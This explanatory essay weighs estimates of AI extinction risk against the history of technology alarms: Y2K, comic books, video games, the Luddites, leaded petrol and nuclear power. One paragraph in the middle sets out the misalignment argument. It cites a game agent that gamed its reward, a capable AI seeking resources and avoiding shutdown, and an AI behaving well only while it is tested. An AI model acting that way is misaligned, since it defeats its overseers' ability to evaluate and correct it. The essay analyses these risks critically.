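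The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the same question to people attending an event at Harvard, and their mean answer before it began was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to come, and the question added the word "unimpeded", so the figure is no guide to what students or Americans think. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. This is not independent confirmation, because nearly a fifth of the models' explanations cited experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published human opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot about extinction may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

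The 2026 panel is the most useful of these sources because it gives dates and states the scenario each estimate assumes. Its medians can be used in the columnist's calculation. On the slow path, a 2 per cent chance of losing at least 800 million people comes to at least 16 million expected deaths by 2100, compared with nearly 90 million road deaths at today's rate. On the rapid path, the figure is at least 80 million, and much higher if the catastrophe kills most of humanity. Whether the column is excessive or modest therefore depends on how fast AI improves, which is in dispute. Safety regulators in other industries often set a limit on the probability of a disaster instead of calculating expected deaths. MIT Sloan, where some of the Delphi researchers work, describes the risks in that study as far above the standard limits.

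Personal estimates from people inside the companies tend to be higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (BBC report relayed by Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). He spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety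 risk*).

Hubinger's figure is much more alarming than the panel's. Even on the rapid path, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Hubinger may know things that the panel does not, since he works with models before the public sees them. But people who already think AI is dangerous are the most likely to choose careers in AI safety, and his is a personal estimate, posted on social media without a calculation that others can check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people whose estimates run from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The list shows that worried experts exist, but not how common they are, because people who think the chance is negligible rarely become known for saying so.

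### Are the estimates only guesses?

Sceptics say that putting a percentage on a guess does not make it evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with little support, including speculative growth models and calculated tipping points. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by an inner life that nobody knows how to detect. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers argue that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. On this view, risk cannot be calculated as loss times probability, because there are no recorded cases from which to estimate the probability. Meanwhile, the most frightening scenario attracts attention and money that could go to addressing harms already under way.

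Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm* (2024), an opinion article by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, calls extinction a fantasy that companies use to distract regulators. Its examples of real harm are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and housing discrimination. A company's motive for repeating a warning, however, has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Hanna and Bender also argued that language models cannot reason and amount to giant Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives stock answers to any question. Their case for calling the danger imaginary relied heavily on that premise, which has become hard to defend because models now work through long technical problems that plainly require reasoning.

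The review by Bareis and colleagues is harder to answer, but it has limits. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and excluded the blogs, books and other unreviewed publications that, as they acknowledge, dominate the debate. Finding many weak papers shows that a field has low standards and gives good reason to distrust any single paper's number, but it does not show that the best argument for the danger is weak.

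The argument that AI could cause a permanent disaster does not depend on machines being conscious. Developers train AI systems to do well on a measurable objective that never quite matches what they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points. A much more capable system that pursued a slightly wrong goal could do a great deal of damage. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off would be useful to it, because they help with almost any goal. It might also behave well only while people were testing it. Competing companies have an incentive to release such a system before they understand it. People usually make technology safe by investigating each disaster and fixing the cause, which fails if the first disaster is permanent.

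Each step is plausible, and researchers can study some of them in existing systems. The weak point is the jump in scale from the boat to catastrophe, because nobody has observed anything in between that would show how likely the later steps are. A chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a broad consensus in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, is a significant threat. It cites, among other figures, a survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. That is a remarkable number of worried specialists, but not a consensus about the size of the risk.

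A critic who calls the road-safety columnist panicked has to be confident that the chance of extinction in ten years is below about 1 in 670. Saying that nobody knows the chance does not support that confidence, so uncertainty helps the sceptics less than they suppose. It also counts against anyone who says that extinction is nearly certain. Present evidence warrants serious concern, but nobody has shown that extinction is certain or that the danger is imaginary.

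### Y2K and the prevention problem

If a feared disaster never happens, the alarm may have been false, or people may have acted on it and prevented the disaster. The standard example is the millennium bug, or Y2K. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s engineers warned of failures in banks, power grids and hospitals, and some commentators forecast the collapse of society. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that they had been misled.

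The Y2K bug caused real failures. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. After 2000 began, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a screening test for Down's syndrome. These failures happened in unrepaired systems, and thousands of engineers had spent years finding similar faults in other systems before they caused harm.

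Critics of the spending on the Y2K bug have good evidence too. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and did much less, yet they also had few serious failures. They may have relied less on computers or bought software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, but that probably doesn't fully explain why they had so few problems. Most likely, the alarm about the bug was warranted, the forecasts of social collapse were not, and some of the money was wasted.

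People can reach even a partial verdict on the Y2K alarm because Y2K was unusually easy to study. The danger had a known date, engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened, and countries that prepared could be compared with countries that prepared less, such as Italy. Extinction by AI has no agreed date, nobody can safely run a full test, and there is no second humanity to compare ours with. If the century ends without a catastrophe, campaigners will be able to credit their own warnings, and critics will be able to call the campaigners hysterical.

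Written forecasts partly solve this problem, provided that people make them in advance and state what they assume about prevention. A warning that harm will follow unless people take certain steps can be checked if nobody takes them. The 2026 panel's experts also gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If one occurs, they put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Members of the public gave only 35 per cent for 2050. An early run of such events, or a long absence of them, would be some evidence of whose judgement to trust on the larger question.

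However, some of the panel's forecasters wrote that they doubted a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures first. Their estimates are low partly because they expect people to be alarmed, so a critic who cites such an estimate to argue that everyone should calm down is arguing against something the estimate depends on.

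## Past alarms about technology and how they turned out

People who doubt an alarm about a new technology often argue that it will look silly in time, as past alarms do now. They seldom check how the old alarms turned out or notice which ones their examples leave out. Socrates feared that writing would weaken the memory, as *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* notes, and nobody worries about that now. Critics in the eighteenth century warned of an addiction to novels, and American parents in the 1930s feared the radio.

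### Media panics and the cycle of research

In the 1990s, the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner named these episodes media panics, meaning moral panics about a new medium, usually over its effects on the young. In Drotner's account, a media panic tends to begin with one shocking case. The debate that follows is emotional and treats the medium as either good or bad, with more attention to the bad. Nearly all the participants are adults, many of them teachers, librarians or critics whose standing depends on older kinds of culture. The debate peaks when a government or a profession steps in, and it fades once there seems to be a solution, such as a code of conduct. By the time the next medium appears, people have forgotten the debate and see the old medium as the wholesome alternative. Drotner thought much of the emotion came from disagreement about how children should grow up, for which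 the medium was a convenient symbol.

A chapter of *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* tests this model on three British histories and finds that it needs some revision. American media historians had meanwhile improvised very similar models, so the pattern is probably more than one scholar's invention. However, the chapter's evidence is almost entirely British and American.

Drotner described the public argument, and the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) asked in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* why decades of research had done so little to settle it. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill for ever, only for it to roll back each time. One of her examples is radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were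 severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and she compared the children to alcoholics.

The cycle starts when a technology spreads quickly among the young while adults are worried about something else, such as teenage violence. Many people assume that technology drives social change and that nobody can steer it, so they blame the new technology for the problem. Politicians then take up the cause, which lets them appear to defend children without tackling poverty or bad schools. They fund studies and leave scientists to find an answer.

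Research then starts from scratch, because psychologists have no general theory of how media affect children. They could not use the work on radio to predict the effects of television. They first ask simply whether the new device harms children. Early studies conflict because one device has many uses and children differ. Researchers next ask which children are harmed and by which content, and eventually whether unhappy children seek out the medium in the first place. By then a newer device has arrived, and public concern and research funding have moved to it. In 1951 one researcher was already complaining that every new worry went through the same stages.

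The answers also come too late to be much use. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She suggests that panels of experts recommend a policy early, on incomplete evidence, and revise it as results come in. In a 2025 article summarised by the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias added that technology companies profit from the delay, citing the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation while withholding data and declining to fund the studies that would supply it. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI researchers from the weaknesses of research on social media and young people.

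In Orben's account, a worry about a technology ends because a newer worry replaces it, usually before anyone has answered the original question. So the fact that an alarm faded is not evidence that it was false.

### Comic books

By the early 1950s about nine in ten American children read comic books, and the comics on sale included bloody crime and horror stories as well as superheroes. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who had founded a clinic for poor patients in Harlem, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that comics helped turn children into delinquents. His evidence was mostly case histories of children he and his colleagues had seen, including quotations from them. He also gave his own readings of the stories, and saw Batman and Robin as a homosexual couple, a damaging charge at the time.

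That spring a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held televised hearings. Senator Estes Kefauver showed the publisher William Gaines one of his covers, on which a man held an axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether it was in good taste. Gaines replied that it was, for a horror comic. Within months publishers drew up the Comics Code, which banned vampires and zombies, required good to defeat evil, and forbade stories that encouraged disrespect for the police. The Code was officially voluntary, but most wholesalers refused comics without its seal. According to CBLDF's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), written for an American group that fights comics censorship, the Code all but destroyed the crime, horror and adventure genres. The number of titles on sale fell from about 650 to about 250 in two years.

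The pressure also swayed people who had been calmer about comics. The Child Study Association of America had defended many comics through the work of Josette Frank, a staff member. Linnea Anderson, an archivist who went through the association's files, writes that it tried to stay professional during the hearings and then hardened its position on "bad comics".

The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers in 2010. Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, went to look for letters from librarians, but by the end of the first day she had begun to see inconsistencies between his book and its sources, she wrote in Boing Boing (2013). Her 2012 article compares the two. The Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* reports that Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other likely causes of their troubles. He presented a truant thirteen-year-old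 girl as an admirer of the jungle heroine Sheena without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had run away from home. He also merged two young men into one patient who fantasised about Batman, and left out their remark that they preferred other heroes. Tilley concluded that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes her, though she also found that some of his evidence was sound.

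Wertham's more basic fault was that he had no comparison group, and this was visible in 1954, when nobody outside the clinic could have known about the altered notes. If nine in ten children read comics, about nine in ten delinquents will read them too, even if comics do no harm. The sociologist Frederic Thrasher had made similar criticisms of Wertham's methods in 1949. The senators doubted that comics would make a well-adjusted child delinquent, and left the industry to regulate itself. Teenage crime remained a problem after the horror comics had gone.

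### Violent video games

Violent video games faced the same accusation in the 1990s, especially after two teenagers who had played the shooting game *Doom* murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. This time researchers ran hundreds of studies with comparison groups. They still disagreed, but less widely than the public argument suggested.

In 2010 the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled results from about 130,000 people and found a correlation of 0.19 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Christopher Ferguson, a critic of Anderson's work, pooled 101 studies of children and teenagers in 2015, using figures adjusted for other influences, and got 0.06. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. They adjusted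 for how aggressive each person was at the start, because aggressive children might choose violent games, and found an effect of about 0.08. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers and their carers, after publishing their analysis plan in advance to keep themselves from hunting for a result, and found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour.

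These correlations are small. If playing violent games were unrelated to aggression, someone who plays them more than average would have a 50 per cent chance of also being more aggressive than average. A correlation of 0.19 raises that chance to about 56 per cent, and one of 0.06 to about 52 per cent. The studies usually measured aggression with a questionnaire or, in a laboratory, by how loud a blast of noise someone gave an opponent. Hardly any of them measured serious crime.

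Arrests of American juveniles for violent crime fell by more than half in the twenty years after 1994, while video games became more popular and more realistic. A large effect of games on violence would be hard to hide in such a trend, though this doesn't prove that games are harmless, since crime was falling for many reasons. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said there was a small, reliable association between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but too little evidence to link the games to violence. This gave some support to parents who thought games might make a child a little more irritable, but not to commentators who blamed games for massacres. Most teenage boys play video games, so it meant little that a killer had played them.

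### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Their complaint was about pay and work, though their name now refers to anyone who dislikes new technology. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

Wage records support the fear. The historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution* gives the average weekly pay of a handloom weaver in Bolton, Lancashire, as 33 shillings in 1795, 14 in 1815, and 5 shillings and sixpence around 1830. Prices also fell after 1815, but by much less. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, lost their trade almost entirely. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* cites figures showing that the number of machine-worked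 shears rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers were out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work.

The croppers were right to blame machines, but the weavers were only partly right. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and some 200,000 handloom weavers, so machines cannot explain much of the fall in weavers' wages up to then. War with Napoleon had shut export markets, and too many people had taken up a trade that was easy to learn. Power looms replaced handloom weaving later. In Nottinghamshire, knitters broke frames of a type more than two hundred years old because they objected to employers using them to make shoddy stockings with untrained labour.

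Economists often cite the Luddites for the mistaken belief that machines destroy work in general. Employment and wages in Britain did grow in the long run, but wages lagged behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12 per cent. A cropper aged thirty in 1812 who expected machines to ruin him was right for the rest of his working life. Breaking frames did not keep out the machines or restore wages.

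### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how the companies behind the additive called it "ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their sales literature.

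In October 1924, workers making the additive for leaded petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms. At least six others had died at two other sites, and workers at one called it "the house of butterflies" because of the insects they hallucinated. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim" over pictures of workers in straitjackets, and New York banned the sale of leaded petrol. The tone of the coverage made the episode look like a scare.

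The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Industry speakers blamed the factory deaths on careless workers, and pointed out that motorists would meet far less lead than factory workers did. They said nobody had shown any harm to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, replied that the poisoning would build up so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control the whole country's exposure when even strict factories poisoned their workers. An official from Ohio's health department, who was also a paid consultant to the company that made the additive, argued that 27 months of public use would already have revealed any poisoning.

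A committee of scientists then had seven months to study 252 men, mostly drivers, garage hands and filling-station attendants. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating, which it never did. For about forty years the industry paid for all the research, and *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) traces how companies financed scientists willing to support them. The leading one, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive and concluded that some lead in the body was natural, although those men worked in the same plant and breathed the same air.

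Independent scientists took up the question in the 1960s and 1970s. An American survey of 1976 to 1980 found that 99.8 per cent of children aged between six months and five years had more than 5 micrograms of lead in a decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American doctors now intervene at 3.5 micrograms. The preindustrial level was about 0.016, so virtually every young child had more than 300 times as much. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million Americans had high lead levels as small children, and that lead lowered the population's combined IQ by 824 million points, or about two and a half points per person. The last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. According to UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’*,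 ending its use prevents more than a million premature deaths each year.

Henderson could not have proved his case against leaded petrol in 1925. The deaths had occurred at much higher doses than any motorist would meet, as the industry pointed out. His alarm was still warranted, because he asked for proof of safety before a known poison went into general use and because there was an alternative. Midgley had promoted petrol blended with alcohol in 1921, before his company invested in lead and began to deny that any substitute existed.

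### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Leaded petrol was a real danger, but critics of regulation cite many cases in which they say the danger was imaginary. Hansen and Tickner tried to check such claims in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. They searched the literature and interviewed people in industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and found 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a risk that did not exist. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner then compared each claim with the latest scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected danger was absent.

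| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody had regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| The remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the American limits on treating food with radiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a blight. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few and that the fear of them is misplaced.

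The figure of four false alarms out of 88 depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. The 32 unsettled cases cannot count for either side. Among the alarms that regulators acted on and science has since settled, 28 were real risks and 4 were false, or one false alarm in eight. The eleven unregulated cases include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which most people would call false alarms whether or not a government acted. Counting all eleven as false gives 15 out of 43, about a third, but that is too many because the eleven also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The share of false alarms therefore lies between an eighth and a third, even in a set of cases that critics of regulation had largely chosen.

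Some alarms classed as "real risk" were still exaggerated. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some high-altitude spruce and fir forests, but the American government's own assessment found that most forests showed no known harm. The review can show whether a danger existed, but it was not designed to show whether the alarm was proportionate.

False alarms can also harm people. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and American experts, fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. Officials had vaccinated about 40 million people when they stopped the programme because of reports of 107 cases of a rare paralysing illness, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was plainly wrong given what people knew then, although two studies had suggested the virus was mild.

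### The tech panic cycle

Some writers use the history of panics to predict how concern about AI will develop. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, describes a "tech panic cycle" in which people first trust a new technology, then grow afraid of it, then lose their fear as they get used to it, and finally move on. Grady, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, places generative AI in the stage of rising fear and advises governments to hold off on new laws aimed at it until the hysteria has passed. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a milder argument. It cites work on "privacy panics", from early portable cameras to drones, and suggests that some of the concern about AI may subside in the same way.

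Leaded petrol went through all four stages. It went on sale in 1923 with little public concern, fear rose after the deaths of 1924, the committee's report calmed that fear, and for decades almost nobody outside the industry thought about it. Waiting for the hysteria to pass would have led a government to act as the American government did.

Lists of past panics can't give the odds that a new alarm is false, because they leave out the alarms that proved right. Suppose that people raised a hundred alarms about technology in the last century and that half proved right. Those fifty would now be known as disasters, like asbestos or thalidomide, and a list of panics would include only the other fifty. Every alarm on the list would be false, even if ninety of the hundred had been right. The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies had the opposite bias, since it included only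 warnings that governments had ignored.

Fears can also fade because people acted on them, as happened with the millennium bug and with cameras. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, complained that instant photographs and gossip newspapers were invading private life, and proposed a legal right to privacy. In 1903 New York made it an offence to use a person's picture in advertising without consent. People got used to cameras, but partly under rules that the alarm had produced.

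For a century, people have claimed that almost every new medium was ruining children in general, and none of these claims has held up in its strong form. That is a fair reason to ask for good evidence when someone makes the claim again, but it is little help in judging alarms about a toxic additive or a machine that does a worker's job.

### What people could have seen at the time

Hindsight makes these cases look easier to judge than they were, so the useful comparison is of what a careful observer could have noticed before the outcome was known.

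In the better-founded alarms, people could identify particular victims of the suspected cause, such as the men who died at the lead plants and the croppers in Yorkshire who lost their work. Wertham pointed to a general rise in delinquency, which had many possible causes, and to patients who had many troubles besides comics. The alarms also differed in whether anyone understood how the harm came about. Doctors had known for centuries what lead does to the body and that it accumulates, and anyone could see that a shearing frame did a cropper's work. Wertham's theory of how comics turned children into criminals had no support outside his own clinics.

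People could also ask which side was avoiding a fair test. Wertham, who accused comics of doing harm, went on without a comparison group after critics had pointed out that he needed one. Lead's defenders cited the lack of evidence of harm, paid for the research themselves and compared exposed men with other exposed men. Wertham's claim was also very broad, since he blamed comics for a large share of what was wrong with American youth, whereas the croppers said that certain machines would put them out of work.

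The tone of an alarm did not show whether it was warranted. The press was at least as lurid about "mad gas" as about comics. Knowing whether the people raising the alarm had a stake in it did not help much either, because the Luddites had an obvious one and were largely right. Expert agreement was also a poor guide, since experts were divided over lead in 1925 but unanimous over swine flu when they met President Ford in 1976.

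None of these signs is conclusive, though they are better at identifying weak alarms than at confirming strong ones. The fear of saccharin rested on tumours in laboratory rats, and scientists later learned that the cause was specific to rats. A handful of cases chosen after their outcomes were known can't establish a rule, and neither can a list of panics chosen the same way.

### Social media and teenagers

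The argument over social media is a media panic in Drotner's sense, but that does not settle whether the alarm is right. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in After Babel, the newsletter that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt founded, sets out seven lines of evidence that the platforms harm young people. One is the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians, for which it cites two surveys from 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey, 44 per cent of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health, and in a British survey, social media and screen time came top of parents' answers. The surveys are good evidence of how worried parents are, but earlier generations of parents were just as sure that radio was harmful.

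Experiments have found a smaller effect. In 2025 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported on a study of about 35,000 American adults, some of whom they had paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it slightly less. A University of Manchester study published in January 2026 followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

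Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, warn against concluding from such results that the concern is overblown. An experiment where a few people log off cannot detect harm that works through a whole group. A girl who quits while her friends stay may feel left out, and her school may still be a worse place than if none of them had joined. The objection is sound, though it also makes the claim of harm harder to disprove. An average for 25,000 pupils would also hide severe harm to a few. Strangers have used social media to blackmail teenagers over nude pictures, and some of the victims have killed themselves.

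The evidence against social media is stronger than Wertham's evidence against comic books, but much weaker than the evidence against lead. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025. If enough of them stay off, researchers will be able to compare whole age groups with and without social media.

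## How one harm turns people against a whole technology

Australia's law covers only a short list of platforms, but other alarms have spread far beyond the harm that caused them. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In November 1987 Italians voted against their own nuclear programme in a set of referendums, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its nuclear power stations, none of which used the Chernobyl design. A narrow AI harm could feed broad anti-AI sentiment in the same way, through spillover, the transfer of blame or distrust from one case to a whole class of things. Spillover can be a mistake or a sensible inference, depending on what the cases have in common.

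### From an accident to a stigma

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both put nuclear power first. Fifteen professional risk assessors put it twentieth, and motor vehicles first. The two lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they thought a bad year could be catastrophic.

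Slovic concluded in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that dread and unfamiliarity account for much of why people fear some dangers more than others. Dread is highest for dangers that people cannot control, that could kill many at once, and that fall on those who get little benefit. Unfamiliarity is highest when a danger is new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, people fear heart disease less than plane crashes, even though it kills hundreds of thousands more, because its victims die one at a time and in different places.

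These qualities affect what people infer from an accident. A train wreck that kills many may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people know roughly how trains work and fail. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control and that worse will follow.

The example of the train comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which tries to explain why dangers that experts call minor sometimes provoke huge reactions. The paper compares society to a radio receiver with many amplifiers. Scientists, officials, reporters, activists and friends each pick out part of what they hear, add an interpretation and pass it on. Four features make the message louder: the volume of coverage, open disagreement among experts, drama, and symbols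 such as the mushroom cloud. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, reporters relayed a warning that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

Amplification can begin with the people who assess the risk. In 1984 the American Environmental Protection Agency, under pressure over contaminated food and water, concentrated on those two sources when it studied ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also released the chemical into the air, but the public heard mainly about food and water. Society also plays down some dangers, and Kasperson and colleagues give radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples.

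Effects then spread to the firm, its industry, and sometimes other technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French makers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

The framework describes such episodes afterwards better than it predicts them, and Kasperson and colleagues admitted that its predictive power was untested. They also denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, yet they used experts' estimates to choose their examples.

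Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) how repetition helps spread alarm. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. When one person voices a worry, others can recall examples more easily and may voice it too. Some people join in because they assume that so many others must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. The belief grows with hardly any new evidence, and activists who understand the process can start it deliberately.

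In February 1989 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported a campaign group's estimate that pesticides, chiefly a chemical called Alar that some growers sprayed on apples, could give thousands of small children cancer. Schools stopped serving apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months. Growers who had never used it also lost sales. The government's estimate of the danger was several times lower, but its officials had already decided that Alar should be taken off the market, so the public alarm sped up a defensible decision.

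The last stage is stigma, when the name alone makes people keep away. Few Americans could say what chemicals lay under Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a waste dump in New York State, but people still associate the name with poison.

### Nuclear power after three accidents

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. The two million people nearest the plant received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives, and Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. The accident nevertheless devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter rules for the whole industry. Nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

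CBS News, sometimes with the *New York Times*, asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

| When | Approved of building more |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, Japan | 43% |

Support was lower after each accident and recovered between the second and the third, as the theory of signals and cascades would predict. Gallup, which asks about nuclear energy in general, found 57 per cent in favour both just before Fukushima and a year later, then 44 per cent in 2016, when gas was cheap, and 61 per cent in 2025. Fear of accidents therefore explains only part of the change in support. General approval also does not mean that people want a reactor nearby. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in Dejan's *Anti-AI sentiment attaches to visible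 AI*, 53 per cent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own area.

The accident at Three Mile Island probably prolonged and deepened a slump in American reactor orders rather than starting it. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, but orders had dried up before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Plants already under construction kept opening, and American nuclear output nearly tripled between 1979 and 2000.

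Fukushima shows how much the reaction to an accident depends on the country. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling, and three reactors melted down. Germany, which has no comparable tsunamis, closed eight of its seventeen reactors that year and the last three in 2023. The country already had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that gained from the issue in a state election two weeks after the tsunami. In Britain, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues found that public opinion of nuclear power hardly changed.

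Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, has compared how many people different sources of electricity kill through accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour they produce. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
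| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes about 2,300 deaths from the stress and disruption of the Fukushima evacuation and 433 from Chernobyl, though the Chernobyl number is disputed. The World Health Organization projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, which would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.07. A report that a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned in 2006 gave an upper figure of 60,000, which would raise the rate to about 0.64, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

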